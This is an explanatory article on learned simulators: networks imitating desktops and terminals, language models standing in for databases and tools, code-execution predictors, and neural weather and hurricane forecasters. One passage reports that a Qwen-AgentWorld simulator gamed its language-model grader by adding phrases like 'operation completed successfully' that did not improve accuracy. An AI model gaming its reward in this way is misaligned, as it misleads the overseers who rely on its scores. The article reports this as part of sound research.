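*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to imitate the desktop of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The network takes mouse movements, clicks and key presses as input and generates the screen at 18 frames a second. Unlike GameNGen, it has a separate component for memory, a recurrent network that updates an internal list of numbers at every step to track details such as open applications and hidden windows. A diffusion network then draws the screen from that list.

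NeuralOS drew the cursor less than two pixels from its correct position on average, because Rivard and colleagues gave the renderer a map of where the cursor should be. Without the map, an earlier version misplaced it by around 100 pixels in each direction. Larger changes to the screen, such as an application opening, were much harder to get right. NeuralOS produced the right kind of change in 37.7 per cent of cases, while always choosing the most common kind would have scored 1.4 per cent. Some of the mismatches were only differences in timing, because a real application doesn't always take the same time to open.

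To test the network's memory, Rivard and colleagues created a folder, closed the file manager and reopened it later. After 256 frames, about 17 seconds, the folder was still there in 62 per cent of trials. When nobody had created a folder, one appeared in only 2 per cent. The network had trained on delays of just 8 frames in this task, so it could retain the folder for much longer than its training examples required. However, a file system that lost 38 per cent of new folders within 17 seconds would be unusable. After 64 frames, the folder was there in only 52 per cent of trials, so the losses don't seem to build up gradually over time.

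NeuralOS can also display programs that don't exist. Rivard and colleagues spliced recordings of DOOM into desktop recordings, and the network learned to simulate opening the game from an icon, playing it and closing it, although nobody had installed DOOM on the computer. This lets people try out an interface before anyone writes the software, but it also means that a working screen is weak evidence of what software is behind it.

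### A network in place of the computer

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, take the idea to its limit. They propose that a network should be the computer, with no operating system or programs underneath. Their formulation has two parts:

```
h_t     = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, u_t)
x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)
```

Here x_t is the current screen, u_t is the user's input, and h_t is the machine's internal state. The function F updates the state using its previous value, the screen and the input. The next screen is a random draw from G(h_t), the distribution of screens that fit the new state. In an ordinary computer, h would be the contents of the memory and disk, F the processor running its programs, and G the code that draws the screen. In a neural computer, F and G are learned, and h is whatever list of numbers training produces.

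The April 2026 prototypes are less ambitious than the formula. Zhuge and colleagues adapted Wan2.1, an existing video generator, and used its latents as h. One prototype imitates a text terminal and another imitates a desktop. They trained the terminal version on clips of about five seconds. None of the tests was closed-loop, so the results don't show whether the state would last through an hour of real use.

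For the desktop version, Zhuge and colleagues used ordinary code to draw a cursor at each recorded position and gave the network those images as a reference. The network then put the cursor in the right place 98.7 per cent of the time. When it received only the cursor's coordinates, its accuracy was 8.7 per cent, or 13.5 per cent with a richer encoding of the coordinates. The network had learned to reproduce a cursor that code had already placed, which is useful for building an interface but much easier than turning mouse coordinates into a picture.

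Training on 110 hours of purposeful desktop use by an AI agent gave better scores for image and video quality than training on 1,000 hours of slow random activity or 400 hours of fast random activity. However, when Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS only on an agent's recordings, the network learned to close a window as soon as the cursor approached the close button, without waiting for a click. They had to add random activity to break the association.

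Zhuge and colleagues used text-recognition software to compare the generated terminal screens with the real ones. After training, 54 per cent of characters and 31 per cent of whole lines were correct, up from 3 and 1 per cent at the start. If errors were independent across characters, a line of 20 characters would be correct only about four times in a million, so the errors must be concentrated in some lines. The written prompts probably explain part of this, since they came from the scripts behind the recordings and already contained the commands that the user typed. For real work, 54 per cent is very low, because one wrong character in a terminal can change which file a name refers to.

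Arithmetic is a more direct test of whether the network computes anything. On 100 simple problems, the neural computer answered 4 per cent correctly. The original Wan2.1 scored 0 per cent, Google's video model Veo 3.1 scored 2 per cent, and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 71 per cent. Zhuge and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for Sora's lead: a stronger underlying model, extra training by reward, or a language model that works out the answer and adds it to the prompt before the video model starts. They lean towards the third, but can't confirm it with their tests.

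That last effect was large in their own network, whose score rose from 4 to 83 per cent when they rewrote the prompts and left the network unchanged. If a user asks the simulated terminal for 17 × 23, the network has to work out 391 from the original prompt, but it only has to draw the digits if the new prompt already contains the answer. Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten prompts can supply such hints or pass the calculation to an outside text system. About half of the arithmetic captions used in training also included the correct answer, which prepared the network to copy. The researchers therefore treat the 83 per cent as evidence that the network follows its prompt, not that it can do arithmetic. A prompt with a deliberately wrong answer would be a good further test, since a network that copies would display the mistake.

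Zhuge and colleagues see the prototypes as an early step towards a "completely neural computer". A user could install any routine in such a machine and use it later, and the machine would change its behaviour only when someone explicitly reprogrammed it. Engineers could replay its actions and undo updates. Ordinary computers already offer much of this. Zhuge and colleagues accept that their current prototypes cannot yet reuse routines stably.

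They argue for continuing on the grounds that conventional programs are exact but brittle, while networks cope better with noise, natural language and tasks that have no precise rules. That is a reasonable argument for letting a network interpret what a user wants, but a poor one for letting it store the user's files or add up an account, where an approximate answer is wrong.

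## Language models that stand in for software

Many AI agents use software only through text. An agent that manages orders or repairs code sends a short piece of text, such as a command or a request for a record, and reads the reply. A language model can write replies of this kind, so developers can use one in place of the database, website, terminal or other tool.

### How a language model plays a database

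Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop. When it sends the call `cancel_order(1042)`, the shop's system returns "Order 1042 cancelled". To replace that system with a language model, a developer writes a prompt that describes the shop and lists the calls the system accepts. The model receives this prompt, all the earlier calls and replies, and the new call, then generates the next reply.

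The description can be very short if the rules are simple. In *Foundation Models as World Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate movement on a grid of 25 squares. They explained in the prompt that "right" adds one to the x coordinate, "up" adds one to the y coordinate, and a move off the grid has no effect. The largest models tested, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, could handle these rules when the prompt included them, but made mistakes at the edges of the grid when they had to infer the rules from a shorter prompt.

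A Linux terminal needs a much longer description. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a family of models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to simulate terminals and other software. The prompt for the terminal has five parts: the task, the permitted actions, the initial state of the machine, some example commands with their output, and an optional instruction about what should happen. One such instruction specifies a machine with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a large software package should download completely but fail to install for lack of room. Later commands should show a full disk and a leftover file.

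This kind of control is one reason developers want simulated software. They can produce a rare failure on demand to test how an agent handles it or train the agent to do better. They also don't need a separate virtual machine for every copy of the agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* adds that a model can imitate systems that agents can't practise on freely because the actions are irreversible, the software is proprietary or no public version exists. Safety researchers also use simulated tools because an agent that misbehaves in them does no real damage.

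### When no program holds the state

When a shop's software cancels an order, it changes the order's status, returns the item to stock and records a refund, even if the reply mentions none of this. A language model standing in for that software only has to write the reply. If an agent later asks how many items are in stock, the model has to infer the answer from the conversation, and nothing guarantees that it will count the returned item. If the agent asks about an order that nobody has mentioned yet, the model makes up the details.

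The Qwen team's formula shows where the state has gone:

```
next reply = f(c, replies so far, calls so far)
```

Here c is the prompt and f is the language model. The formula has no separate term for the state, so anything the software should remember has to appear in the text or follow from it. Language models can process very long histories, and the Qwen team trained its models on up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Forgetting is therefore less of a problem than it was for GameNGen, the DOOM simulator whose input covers only the last three seconds of play. Working out consequences that no earlier reply mentioned is harder.

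Simulating chance is also difficult for a language model, which has to imitate a random number generator where a program would call one. Sasso and colleagues asked each of a set of older models for 1,000 random grid locations, and none came close to choosing all the squares equally often. A developer can avoid the problem by drawing the number in ordinary code and putting it in the prompt.

Ordinary code can hold the state too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text simulators, distinguish models that write out the whole next state from models that predict only what changes. Writing out everything works well when the state is short. Predicting changes suits web pages, which can run to thousands of tokens although a click alters only a few elements. If code then applies the predicted changes to a stored copy, everything else stays exactly as it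 was. However, the code will store a wrong change just as reliably, and a change that the model leaves out never happens. (The survey also covers language models that write the simulator as a program, which is a different approach.)

### Text games in 2024

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure how well language models simulate text games, in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They collected 76,369 transitions from 31 games about everyday and scientific tasks. The games recorded each state as a structured list of objects and their properties, so they could compare a predicted state with the true one item by item.

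"Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?" separates the direct effect of an action from what the environment then does by itself. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the environment then fills the cup. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1 per cent of direct changes, but at most 49.7 per cent of the changes that followed from the environment. When it had to predict both together, its accuracy was at most 59.9 per cent. Most errors involved properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as the temperature of bath water.

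Four of the researchers did the same task by hand on five of the games that GPT-4 found hardest, and averaged 80 per cent to GPT-4's 49 per cent. If errors are independent, a simulator that is right on 59.9 per cent of steps has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right.

GPT-4 predicted steps that left the state unchanged more accurately than steps that changed it. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports the same gap in a model trained on this dataset with reinforcement learning. That model scored 74 per cent on steps of the first kind and 33 per cent on the second. Language models have become much stronger since 2024, so GPT-4's scores from that year are now mainly a baseline, but the gap has appeared again in newer models.

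### Correct replies and wrong states

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 400 calls to 167 small software systems, such as a login service and a fund manager's records. Real code runs these systems, so the researchers could record exactly what each call did. Each model received the system's complete state before the call, the call and the tool's source code. It had to write the reply and list every change to the state.

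The benchmark scores the two outputs separately. The reply must match the real one exactly. A program scores the state by applying the model's listed changes to the old state and comparing the result with the real new state. The test is easier than normal use because the model is given the old state, which it would normally have to reconstruct from the conversation.

When a call should have left the state unchanged, the models got the state right 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but a model that never listed any changes would score 100 per cent. When a call should have changed the state, they got the new state right only 10 to 23 per cent of the time. Their replies to these calls were often much more accurate. GLM-5, for example, wrote the correct reply to 82 per cent of them but produced the correct state for 21 per cent.

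The original test had as few as four samples for some numbers of changes, so Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 100 samples for each number. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the seven models.

| Changes the call should make | State correct, original test | State correct, larger test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
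| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

Accuracy recovers somewhat at seven changes because many of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking consecutive dates in a booking calendar. The models did much worse when a call required several different changes in different parts of the state.

One call in the benchmark checks a one-time password, the short code that a login service sends to a user's phone. The real software records that the verification succeeded, saves the time, updates the record of attempts, marks the password as used and updates the user's session. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly the right reply but listed only the last three of these five changes, so the simulated service has marked the password as used but has no record that the verification succeeded. The agent reads a normal reply and carries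 on. A later call that looks for that record may then fail for a reason the agent cannot see.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 listed the same three changes and also gave a correct reply. For these two models, as well as Gemini and GPT-5.4, Liu and colleagues report that 50 to 64 per cent of the state failures involving three or more changes came with a correct reply. Their breakdown by number of changes mostly gives higher figures, including 73 to 90 per cent at five changes. Someone who monitored only the replies would miss these failures.

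Other errors are visible in the reply. In a wildlife database, three of the models rejected valid observations over supposedly invalid latitudes, such as 38.75 degrees. The tool's code had no rule against these latitudes.

The scoring is too strict about values that exist only once the code runs. Qwen3.5 listed all five changes for the password call but failed because its time was 34 seconds off. No model could have known the time, because the clock reading wasn't in the prompt. Such values occur in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Even if we counted every such failure as correct, GPT-5.4 would have got only about 42 per cent of these calls right, instead of 19 per cent.

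The main runs also used the models' non-thinking modes, in which they answer without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the models scored 19 to 25 per cent on calls that change the state. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10 to 19 per cent, and the other six models' scores changed by less than three points. Reasoning wasn't enough to solve the problem for these models, though newer ones may do better.

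EnvSimBench uses tools whose code is available, because the researchers needed reference answers. Anyone who wanted the right answer from one of these tools could run the code instead of a simulator. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to software whose rules are hidden, which is where a simulator would be most useful.

### Training a model to simulate

The seven models in EnvSimBench were general-purpose. Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion weights, on 6,230 examples from other systems. It got 45.3 per cent of all states right, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven. Its lead came from calls with up to four changes, and it still scored only 2 per cent on calls with five.

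Training on a single environment can do far more. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied five text environments. They recorded tens of thousands of runs with GPT-4o acting as the agent in four of them and used an existing dataset for the fifth. They then trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights to predict the environment's next reply, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

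| Environment | Best untrained model, given three examples | Trained 7-billion-weight model | Long-run consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to many tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

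To measure long-run consistency, the researchers let an agent carry out a task inside the simulator and then replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A value near 1 means plans made in the simulator work about as well in the real environment as plans made there.

The high values for the first three environments are good evidence that a language model can simulate a small world with fixed rules for many steps. WebShop was harder because the model had to invent search results for a large catalogue. When the researchers started each run with real search results, consistency for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

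Consistency also depended on which agent used the simulator. The weaker agent GPT-4o-mini often took actions that were rare in GPT-4o's recordings. In TextWorld, the simulator marked all of GPT-4o-mini's runs as successes, but only 69 per cent succeeded on replay. More varied training data improved consistency in a smaller SciWorld experiment. When Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with 1,000 runs from each of four agents, consistency for GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

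These results are compatible with EnvSimBench's. Each simulator was trained on tens of thousands of runs from the environment it was tested in, whereas the EnvSimBench models were given only the code and the current state for each of 167 systems. The consistency measure is also more lenient, because a wrong state doesn't lower the score if the task never depends on it.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software development and text descriptions of phone and desktop screens. The Qwen team trained its models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with these environments. The models first learned to predict an environment's replies, then learned to reason before predicting, and finally went through reinforcement learning. Another language model supplied most of the reward by grading each predicted reply for format, factual accuracy,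 consistency, realism and quality.

The simulator began to earn more of this reward by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which did not make the reply more accurate. In response, the team gave the grader stricter instructions and added programs that checked some of the replies and supplied a tenth of the reward.

To test the simulators, the team recorded five strong agents working in real environments and selected 2,170 of the environments' replies for the simulators to predict. A grader compared each prediction with the real reply and scored it out of 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The smaller one improved from 47.7 to 56.4. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8, because predicting its replies requires knowledge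 of what is on the web.

Some of what the models learned in one domain transferred to others. When the team used reinforcement learning to train an earlier model only on terminals, its score rose by 14 points on terminals and by almost 12 points each on software development and web search.

The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, but the gain over the starting models is substantial. The test is more lenient than EnvSimBench about details a simulator can't predict, such as clock times, which need only be plausible. However, it grades only the visible reply, so a simulator that repeated Gemini's password mistake would lose no marks until a later reply exposed the error. The team calls state the bottleneck because predictions become less faithful when the prompt doesn't describe the initial state in enough detail.

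### Predicting what a program will do

The purest case of a language model standing in for software is predicting what happens when a given program runs. The rules are all in the code, the state is the values of the variables, and anyone can obtain the ground truth by running it. Take this short Python function:

```
def sum_of_squares(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(n):
        total = total + k * k
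    return total
```

For sum_of_squares(3), the loop runs three times, with k equal to 0, 1 and 2. The total starts at 0 and is still 0 after the first pass, then 1 after the second and 5 after the third. An execution trace lists the lines in the order they run, with the values of the variables at each point.

Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), is a language model with 32 billion weights, trained on ordinary text and code and on such traces from more than 120 million Python functions. It learned to predict from the code and a starting point which line runs next and what the local variables contain afterwards. The traces leave out global variables and outside effects, such as changes to a file, so they cover less than a simulated database would need.

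Meta's researchers tested the model on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions. It gave the correct result 88 per cent of the time when it wrote out the whole trace, but 58 per cent when it predicted the result in one step. About 97 per cent of the states in its traces were exactly right. When it reasoned in ordinary language, it was correct 94 per cent of the time but used more than twice as many tokens.

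In smaller models trained for comparison, adding the traces raised the score on CruxEval, which tests how well a model predicts the behaviour of short programs, from 45 to 74 per cent. The score for fixing bugs in real software stayed at about 18 per cent.

A computer runs any of these functions in a fraction of a second and gets the right answer, so a prediction is useful only when the code can't be run or running it wouldn't answer the question. The code may be incomplete, for example, or need a system that isn't available. *CWM* also proposes a "neural debugger" that could jump to a later line, or work backwards to an input that would produce a given state. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) develops this idea and reports accurate predictions of a program's variables as a user steps through it.

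Another such question is whether a program will ever stop. Running a program can't show that it never stops, because it might stop just after we give up waiting. Meta's researchers collected 230 small programs, half of which never stop, and their model judged 94 per cent of them correctly when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-32B did equally well, so training on traces doesn't seem to explain the model's accuracy.

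They warn that in real software, loops that stop outnumber endless ones by hundreds or thousands to one. If the 6 per cent error rate applied equally to both kinds, checking 1,000 loops, one of them endless, would raise about 60 false alarms.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined the errors Meta's model makes. Some traces grew so long that the model ran out of tokens before the end. Most of the other errors involved strings (pieces of text inside a program). The model made no mistakes on 70 programs that applied five functions in a row to data other than strings, such as numbers and lists. When the functions worked on strings, its accuracy fell from 75 per cent for two in a row to 25 per cent for five.

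Rahmani attributes this to the way language models divide text into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token alone, but inside the string "a-.-.b" they fall into different tokens. A model that has to split the string at "-." may therefore fail to find it. An ordinary program avoids this problem because it compares the characters one by one.

A second test measured how long the model could keep track of a program's state. Each program shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times, and the model had to give the final values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, even though it wrote out all five values after each one. It usually failed because it miscopied the next line of the program and then carried out the wrong shuffle. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was right 90 per cent of the time after 128 shuffles.

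For programs like these, a few lines of ordinary code could supply the next instruction, leaving the model to predict only the new values. Most real programs also contain conditions and loops, where the next line depends on the current values, so one wrong value can make the rest of the trace follow the wrong path. A Python interpreter avoids this error because it stores the position of the next instruction and evaluates each condition exactly.

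## Networks that stand in for scientific solvers

Scientific programs are better candidates for replacement by a neural network than a Python interpreter is. Surrogates approximate numerical solvers, which are programs that compute, for example, the weather, the flow of air over a wing or the motion of a molecule. A solver's answer is already approximate, and one run can occupy a large computer for hours.

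### How a solver controls its error

Most physical laws take the form of differential equations, which state how fast a quantity changes at each point and moment. A computer can't store infinitely many points, so a solver first discretises the problem, dividing space and time into small pieces. For heat spreading along a metal rod, it cuts the rod into cells and stores one temperature for each. At every time step it updates cell i from its own temperature and those of its two neighbours:

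```
new u[i] = u[i] + r * (u[i-1] - 2*u[i] + u[i+1])
```

Here r equals D × dt / dx², where D measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal, dt is the time step and dx is the length of a cell. If five cells have temperatures of 0, 0, 100, 0 and 0, and r is 0.25, then one step later they have temperatures of 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0. The total is still 100, because the heat that leaves one cell enters its neighbors.

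With r equal to 1, the same line of code gives 0, 100, −100, 100 and 0, and the errors grow with further steps. Mathematicians have proved that this can't happen if r is at most 0.5. With r held fixed, halving the cell length cuts the remaining error to about a quarter, so an engineer can estimate the error by running the solver on two grids and comparing the answers.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation. Halving dx with r fixed means dividing dt by four, so the solver has twice as many cells and takes four times as many steps. In three dimensions it has eight times as many cells, and the work grows 32-fold. Other schemes allow longer steps, but each step requires solving a large system of equations.

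A surrogate avoids most of the steps. Developers run the solver many times, save states that lie far apart in time, and train a network to predict each saved state from the one before it. If the solver takes 1,000 steps between saved states, a single pass through the network replaces all 1,000. The network can often use a coarser grid as well, and it runs efficiently on graphics chips. However, it has no equivalent of the limit on r, and refining a grid doesn't shrink its error at a known rate. Generating the training data also takes computing time, so a surrogate trained on 10,000 solver runs saves none overall until it has replaced at least 10,000 more.

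### Messages between particles

One common design treats matter as a graph, a set of points with links between them. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues used it for water, sand and a sticky paste in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020). Their network computes each step as follows:

1. It gives every particle a list of numbers that encodes its material, its last five velocities and its distance from the walls, and links it to all particles within a fixed radius.
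2. For each link, a small network takes the lists of the two particles and their relative position, and computes a message.
3. Each particle adds up its incoming messages, and a second small network uses the sum to update the particle's list.
4. The second and third steps repeat ten times, so that a particle's influence can spread across ten links.
5. A last network converts each list into an acceleration, and ordinary code uses it to update the particle's speed and position.

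In symbols, with h for a particle's list and e for the relative position, one round is:

```
m_ij  = f(h_i, h_j, e_ij)
h_i   = g(h_i, sum of m_ij over all neighbours j)
```

The functions f and g are the same for every pair and every particle, so the network can run with any number of particles. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on single steps with thousands of particles, and it worked for thousands of steps and with at least ten times as many particles. But the forces that f computes between two particles don't have to be equal and opposite, so momentum may not be conserved unless the designers build that rule in.

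The ten rounds also limit how far an effect can travel. In water, a change of pressure at one end of a tank affects the other end almost immediately, and ten short links may not reach that far. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the meshes that engineers use for cloth, metal parts and airflow. Its networks ran 10 to 100 times faster than the solvers that produced their training data.

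### Fields as sums of waves

The Fourier neural operator, which Li, Kovachki and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets distant points affect one another in a single layer. It relies on the Fourier transform, a calculation that rewrites a field, such as the temperature across a plate, as a sum of waves. Long waves describe the broad pattern and short ones the fine detail. Each layer of the network transforms the field v, multiplies the longest waves by learned weights R, discards the others and transforms the result back. It also applies a learned matrix W to the values at each point separately, adds the two results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function s:

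```
new v(x) = s( W v(x) + inverse_transform( R * transform(v) )(x) )
```

The original network stacks four such layers. A long wave covers the whole plate, so changing its weight changes the field everywhere. The weights belong to waves rather than grid points, so a network trained on a coarse grid can also run on a fine one. It may still get the fine detail wrong, because the short waves that carry the detail pass only through W and s.

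### Learning to forecast the weather

Learned simulators have done best against good solvers in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading solver on a grid of about 9 kilometres, which is too coarse to represent individual clouds. Such solvers use hand-written formulas to estimate the average effect of processes too small for the grid, and these formulas are a major source of error. A network can learn the same effect from records of past weather, so it could beat the solver. A network trained only on a solver's output would normally inherit the solver's mistakes.

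Developers train weather networks on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, because nobody has measured the whole atmosphere at every moment. A forecasting centre makes a reanalysis by running a solver through the past and repeatedly correcting it with observations. Developers usually use ECMWF's ERA5. Forty years of it, with one state every six hours, give about 58,000 examples. The network learns to predict the state 6 to 24 hours ahead from the latest one or two states. To make a ten-day forecast, it repeatedly takes its own output as input.

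The weather model GraphCast passes messages over a mesh that covers the globe. The mesh has both long and short links, so information can cross an ocean in a few rounds. After training GraphCast on single six-hour steps, its developers trained it further on runs of up to three days, in which each prediction, including its errors, became input to the next step.

The networks' success is surprising because they have so little data to learn from. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would need 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed searching the archive for a day almost identical to today. Networks don't need such a close match, because they fit a smooth function to all the days together and can apply what they learn in one region to similar events in another.

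A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass east or west of an island, the average is a weak smear over both paths. Newer forecasters therefore produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts from the same starting point. Many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score:

```
score = average |member - truth|  -  1/2 * average |member - other member|
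```

A lower score is better. The score falls as members get closer to the truth (the first term) and as they differ more from one another (the second term). On average, it is lowest when the ensemble spreads out as widely as the real outcomes do.

### The hurricane record

Google DeepMind used this score to train WeatherNext Cyclones, which it published in *Nature* in August 2026. At each six-hour step, the model predicts the global weather and the position, strongest wind and size of every tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes and typhoons). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the training data as nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data plus the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The storm records are needed because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds.

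DeepMind's hurricane model made three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 that were on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a TPU chip. Forecasters received 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and receive 1,000 in 2026, which helps them see unlikely but dangerous outcomes. The model's grid cells are 28 kilometres wide, much larger than those of specialised hurricane solvers, and DeepMind says nobody fully understands how it predicts storm strength so well at this resolution.

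Forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) are a demanding comparison because its forecasters combine many models with their own judgement. After each season, the NHC compares every forecast with the best reconstruction of where the storm went. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. For storm tracks, the baseline uses the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, but not the surrounding weather. If the baseline misses by 500 kilometres and a forecast misses by 140, the forecast's skill is 72 per cent. The NHC's official two-day track forecasts for the Atlantic reached that figure in 2025.

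DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead that year, though the comparison leaves out the season's first two storms. In the eastern Pacific it excelled from 48 to 120 hours. The Atlantic had only 13 named storms, so one season's results could have made the model look better than it is, but it has kept its lead. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that in the Atlantic and Pacific, up to 6 September 2026, the model's track forecasts beat the NHC's by as much as 30 per cent at five days, while its storm-strength forecasts were about level.

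*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore in the western Panhandle, near Destin.

The NHC began using AI models in its operations in 2025, so its official forecasts already draw on the model that outscores them. Forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy by changing a forecast gradually because, as Lowry explains, people who order evacuations can't act on one that swings back and forth every six hours. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones.

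A newer version, WeatherNext 3, became publicly available in September. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced its use in Search, Maps and the Gemini app.

Weather suits this method because every forecast can be compared with observations within days, and forecasting centres have long-established ways to score it. If a model drifts away from the real atmosphere, its published scores get worse. The model also restarts from a fresh estimate of the weather several times a day, so its errors have at most about two weeks to grow. ECMWF still uses a solver to combine observations into the starting state that the network needs.

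### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Daily scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, but people need forecasts most when the weather is extreme. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how well a model forecasts intense storms when such storms are missing from its training data. They trained several copies of FourCastNet, a forecaster built on Fourier neural operators, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one copy on all the data, a second without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and two others without these storms in just the North Atlantic or just the western Pacific. They then used each copy to forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

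All the copies were about equally accurate on global weather. But the copy trained without any storms above category 2 typically predicted about category 2 for the category 5 storms. It hadn't learned from weaker storms how a strong one develops. This failure didn't show in the global score because cyclones cover only about half a per cent of the globe. The copies trained without strong storms in just one ocean did better there, which suggests that they had learned from storms elsewhere.

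Networks have similar trouble with other rare events. *Physics-Based Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2026), by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, found that ECMWF's solver was more accurate than GraphCast and two other networks on record heat, cold and wind. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested the network Pangu-Weather on storm tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather beat the solvers overall but did worse than them on storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

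Those studies mostly examined networks that give a single forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer networks that produce ensembles and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. For each storm, they turned the predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability lay along the storm's actual path.

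| Network | Storms scored | Share on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106, from 2021–2023 | 58% |
| GenCast | 106, from 2021–2023 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 41, from 2025 | 78% |
| FGN | 41, from 2025 | about 90% |

FGN is the DeepMind method behind WeatherNext Cyclones. Its advantage over ECMWF's ensemble was proportionally larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which counts against the idea that networks do well only in ordinary weather. The scores cover only the ensemble members in which the right storm appeared. This doesn't explain FGN's lead, because the storm appeared in more of its members (79 per cent) than of ECMWF's (66 per cent).

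Predicting storm strength is still a weakness of the networks. FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the solver's average error stayed within 10 per cent. The spread of the networks' ensembles also didn't match their real uncertainty. Chalumeau and colleagues measured wind in the gridded weather maps, whereas WeatherNext Cyclones predicts each storm's strongest wind as a separate output learned from storm records. Predicting it separately may be why the model scores well on strength in the NHC's waters.

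ECMWF's own learned forecaster had a worse version of the same fault. Lowry says its 2025 forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple climatology. In August, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues introduced a correction, described in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026). It cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms, but it doesn't yet apply to the ensemble.

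These results resolve part of Sun and colleagues' concern. Current networks can forecast the paths of strong storms very well. But their training data included strong storms, so we can't infer from their success how they would forecast a storm stronger than any on record. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 2025 test on a current model, removing the strongest storms before training.

### The missing butterfly

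The butterfly effect is the idea that a tiny disturbance can grow until it changes the weather everywhere. In a solver, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so making the starting data a thousand times more precise barely extends how far ahead a forecast is useful. Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks this effect. Small disturbances grow slowly in it, and at the same rate whatever their size.

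Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the cause to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on records of varying completeness from a standard test system, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables made good forecasts but had no butterfly effect. When a network was trained on the complete record, small errors grew rapidly, as they do in the test system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

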